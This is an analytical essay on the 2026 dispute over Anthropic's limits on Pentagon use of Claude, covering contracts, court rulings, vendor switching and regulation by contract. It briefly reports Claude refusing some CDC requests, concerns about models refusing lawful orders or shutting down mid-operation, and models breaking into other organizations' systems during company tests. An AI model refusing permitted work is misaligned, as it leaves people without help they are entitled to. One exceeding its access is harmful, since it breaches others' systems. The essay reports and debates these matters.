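| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's amended terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons, tied to law and Pentagon policy |
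| Who interprets them | Anthropic wanted bans that the Pentagon could not set aside | The Pentagon, at least until a dispute is settled |
| Who can enforce them | Anthropic, but only through the contract | OpenAI says it can, through software it controls |

The word "intentionally" matters because the government often describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental. Laperruque cites location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were Americans, the military would have had the movements of nearly a million Americans without deliberately tracking any. If the contract banned mass surveillance, Anthropic could argue that this broke it. Under OpenAI's amended terms, the Pentagon could answer that it had not intended to watch Americans, and that searching data it already holds is not surveillance. The government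 has long made the second argument to defend other programs.

Laperruque works for a civil liberties group and was writing before the public had seen the full contract, so other clauses may close some of these gaps. But Anthropic had seen the same problem in its own talks. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's last offer included some of Anthropic's language, but that Anthropic didn't think the offer would stop the department from setting the limits aside when it judged that necessary (*OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026).

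OpenAI seems to have had better means of enforcement than Anthropic. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with filters that OpenAI operates and updates and with cleared employees involved. Anthropic handed its model over to the Pentagon or a contractor and could not see what the military typed into it, change it or shut it off. Amodei later told reporters he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike that killed children in Minab.

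Anthropic had clear limits but no way to enforce them. OpenAI said it had a way to enforce its own limits, which were looser. Tillipman doubts that OpenAI's filters would hold up in a dispute, and asks whether the filter or the "any lawful use" clause would take precedence if a filter blocked something lawful. Altman told employees that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions, and that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

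### The released contract papers

In September 2026 the news outlet The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract papers that it had obtained by suing the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that, besides selling software, all four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on coming models and take part in simulated exercises. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and sample tasks for testing their models.

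The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future products. This could help a buyer that lacks experts, because developers know things about their models that no outsider does. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that the companies have a conflict of interest. She says their forecasts have included little evidence and focused on risks that make the companies look important. She would rather the public relied on independent assessments.

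One version of the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI, labeled P00003, asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a request. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI had agreed to that version. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the clause appeared only in a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it.

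The evidence doesn't settle whether the signed contract included the clause. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and that none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for the clause. If OpenAI's account is right, the company refused it despite having eager rivals.

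OpenAI's February 27 amendment contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. This difference may mean little, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

The papers also suggest that the Pentagon chose vendors for its classified work by expanding the prototype agreements of 2025. Its unexplained choice of four companies in July 2025 therefore largely determined who could replace Claude on classified networks in early 2026.

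### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had labeled it a risk under two laws. On March 26 the federal court in California temporarily blocked one label, along with Trump's order to the other agencies. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other label, giving more weight to the military's choices during a war than to one company's financial losses. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could therefore keep selling to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon.

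The final rulings split the same way. On August 27 the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

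On September 25 the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority found it reasonable to label Anthropic a risk after the company refused to allow the two disputed uses, and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20. The legal commentary *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned similar rulings before.

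### Moving off Claude

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, Michael said the companies supported the military "for all lawful use cases" and that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on one model. Several of the eight mainly sell chips or computing power, so the Pentagon got fewer than eight leading models. An executive at Oracle, which hosts other firms' models, counted four replacements for Anthropic.

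In early March the department had told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. On September 10 Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow that month. He told reporters that the work on Palantir's Maven platform had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

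That is a slow switch for a chatbot but a quick one for government technology. Replacing Claude inside Maven was far easier than replacing Maven would be, because Palantir's map, data connections and trained users stayed in place. Some civilian offices switched even faster. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform as soon as Trump gave his order, and staff could keep using other companies' models there.

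### Did rivals bargain the limits away?

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon's suppliers had included its two limits since the military began using Claude, and the government still gave the company security clearances and a $200 million agreement. By February 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with three rivals, and Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had no such concerns. OpenAI signed that week. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want."

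Extra vendors weaken use restrictions because the buyer needs only one vendor willing to sell without restrictions beyond the law. Suppose each vendor independently has a 25 percent chance of being willing to sell on those terms. The chance that at least one agrees rises from 25 percent with one vendor to about 68 percent with four (1 − 0.75⁴) and about 90 percent with eight. In reality vendors watch one another, and the others had all seen what happened to Anthropic, which probably made them more willing to agree.

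Use restrictions appear in the contract, so the buyer can quickly find a vendor willing to accept its terms, but quality that the buyer can't see is hard to compare no matter how many vendors there are.

But competition doesn't explain everything. Hegseth's memo set the new policy for every vendor, and he might have issued it even if Anthropic had been the only one. His threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that the rivals were not yet good enough substitutes, since a buyer with a ready replacement has no need to compel the first vendor. And the punishment went far beyond anything an ordinary customer could inflict. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the ceiling of its agreement. That estimate comes from a litigant, but losing every customer that works with the military is a greater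 threat than losing one contract.

Competition also created pressure for stricter limits. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days. It was competing for the Pentagon's business, but also for staff and for ordinary customers who preferred stricter limits. The pressure worked because the dispute was public, which is unusual for a military contract.

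Anthropic regained some bargaining power in April, when it announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and briefed officials across the government on it. News reports soon said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had started using it. The reports don't give the terms the agency accepted, but they show that officials were willing to deal with a company they had labeled a security risk when no one else had a comparable product.

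### Are the limits themselves a safety problem?

The Pentagon has a serious argument that use restrictions make AI products less safe for the people who rely on them. Software that refuses a lawful order during a battle has failed, whatever the reason. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

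In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Nobody reported any harm, but a similar refusal during an emergency could be harmful.

For the military's version of Claude, the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Michael originally claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and said it feared that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss such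 a change. Much of the evidence on Anthropic's lack of access came from the company itself, though the government offered nothing to contradict it.

The judges in Washington put more weight on unpredictability. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason for caution about any AI model in a war, but a weaker reason for preferring one vendor to another, because the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. The government's remaining reason was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

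OpenAI's arrangement makes the reliability argument harder to accept as the whole explanation. If OpenAI controls filters that run while the military uses its model, it has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. The Pentagon agreed to that, though its request for minimal refusals suggests it may have planned to keep the filters loose.

Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would have been an operational problem, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a wider role in military decisions, but even this narrow role was poorly designed. Agreeing on an exception in advance, such as one for missile defense, would have avoided the need to call.

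The Pentagon's supporters also make an argument about democracy that doesn't depend on how the software works. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. If vendors could decide which lawful uses of their software to allow the military, a company with very different views from Anthropic's could also impose its own, perhaps by refusing to help defend a particular ally.

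Anthropic accepted much of the argument from democracy. It said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. A government that dislikes a company's terms can buy elsewhere, which respects both the voters' authority and the company's freedom to decline. The argument therefore supports the Pentagon's right to leave, but not punishing a company for its terms.

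The argument is also weaker when no court or legislature has examined the use. Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying Americans' data from brokers, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice. In such cases, "any lawful use" means any use that the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful.

### More vendors and less time to test

Having several vendors benefited product safety. Michael pointed out that if the Pentagon's only model had fallen behind its rivals, troops would have been stuck with it. A department with four connected models can also move work away from one that turns out to have a serious flaw. The Air Force gained similar flexibility by splitting its engine orders.

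There is little public evidence that the replacements are safer than Claude. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But he had led the break with Anthropic, so he had reason to favor the replacements, and user preference and speed don't measure how often a model misidentifies a target. No one has published error rates for the old and new models on the same military tasks.

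Critics worry that the Pentagon is moving too fast to find such errors. In his January memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. Tillipman objects that the memo treats oversight as an obstacle. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept with its lawsuit, noted that models like those now informing military decisions had broken into other organizations' systems during companies' own tests only weeks earlier. OpenAI reached its classified agreement in a few days, and Altman called it rushed, though a quick contract doesn't rule out longer testing before use.

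Unclassified deployment moved more slowly. ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil on August 31 after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Security testing mostly checks whether outsiders can break in or data can leak out, so it may not reveal that a model gives a confident summary of an out-of-date intelligence file.

More vendors also mean more models to test. Suppose, using invented figures, that each company replaces its model every three months and the Pentagon's testers can do 240 weeks of work a year.

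| Vendors | New versions a year | Testers' time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 weeks |
| 4 | 16 | 15 weeks |
| 8 | 32 | 7.5 weeks |

The Pentagon could keep the same depth of testing by hiring more testers, skipping some versions or giving each model only the tasks it does best. If it does none of these, having more vendors will strengthen its bargaining position but make its testing less thorough.

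Hegseth's remark about other vendors may also have discouraged candor. By warning about autonomous weapons, Anthropic told the Pentagon where it thought its product would fail. If the Pentagon rewards companies that raise no such concerns, it will hear fewer of them, whether or not the products are any better. The Pentagon might have received the warning better if Anthropic had given it as technical advice, without a contractual ban attached. OpenAI seems to have taken that approach. Altman told staff that the department would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinions on whether particular operations were good ideas.

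### Regulation by contract

Tillipman thinks both companies were attempting "regulation by contract", in which private agreements rather than laws set the rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that contracts do this badly. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so Anthropic's limits did not restrict the military's use of OpenAI's model. The public has no part in writing a contract, and the parties can change it at any time. OpenAI changed its contract within days and announced the new terms in a social media post.

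Vendors also have weak means of enforcing contract limits on how the government uses their AI. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that thinks the government has broken a term normally has to keep working and seek compensation later. By the time the claim is decided, the surveillance or strike is long past. Other transaction agreements don't guarantee even that process, because the parties write their own dispute rules. A vendor can threaten to withdraw its product, but this does nothing about the particular use it objects to. According to Tillipman, The Washington Post reported that officials were ready to use government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before the military had a replacement.

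Her argument about the limits of contracts is persuasive, and it counts against the Pentagon's position as much as Anthropic's. An "any lawful use" clause leaves the rules to laws that Congress mostly wrote before these systems existed. Still, she was writing in March, when little of the contract language was public, and contract limits have some value while Congress decides whether to act. Anthropic's limits were imperfect, but they led to the first wide public argument about whether the military may use AI to analyze purchased data on Americans.

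A law would also solve the bargaining problem. The Pentagon can avoid a vendor's limit by choosing another vendor, but a law would apply whichever vendor it chose, and careful vendors would lose no business by following it. Someone would still have to check how the military uses these systems on classified networks, where some vendors can't see what their own models are doing.
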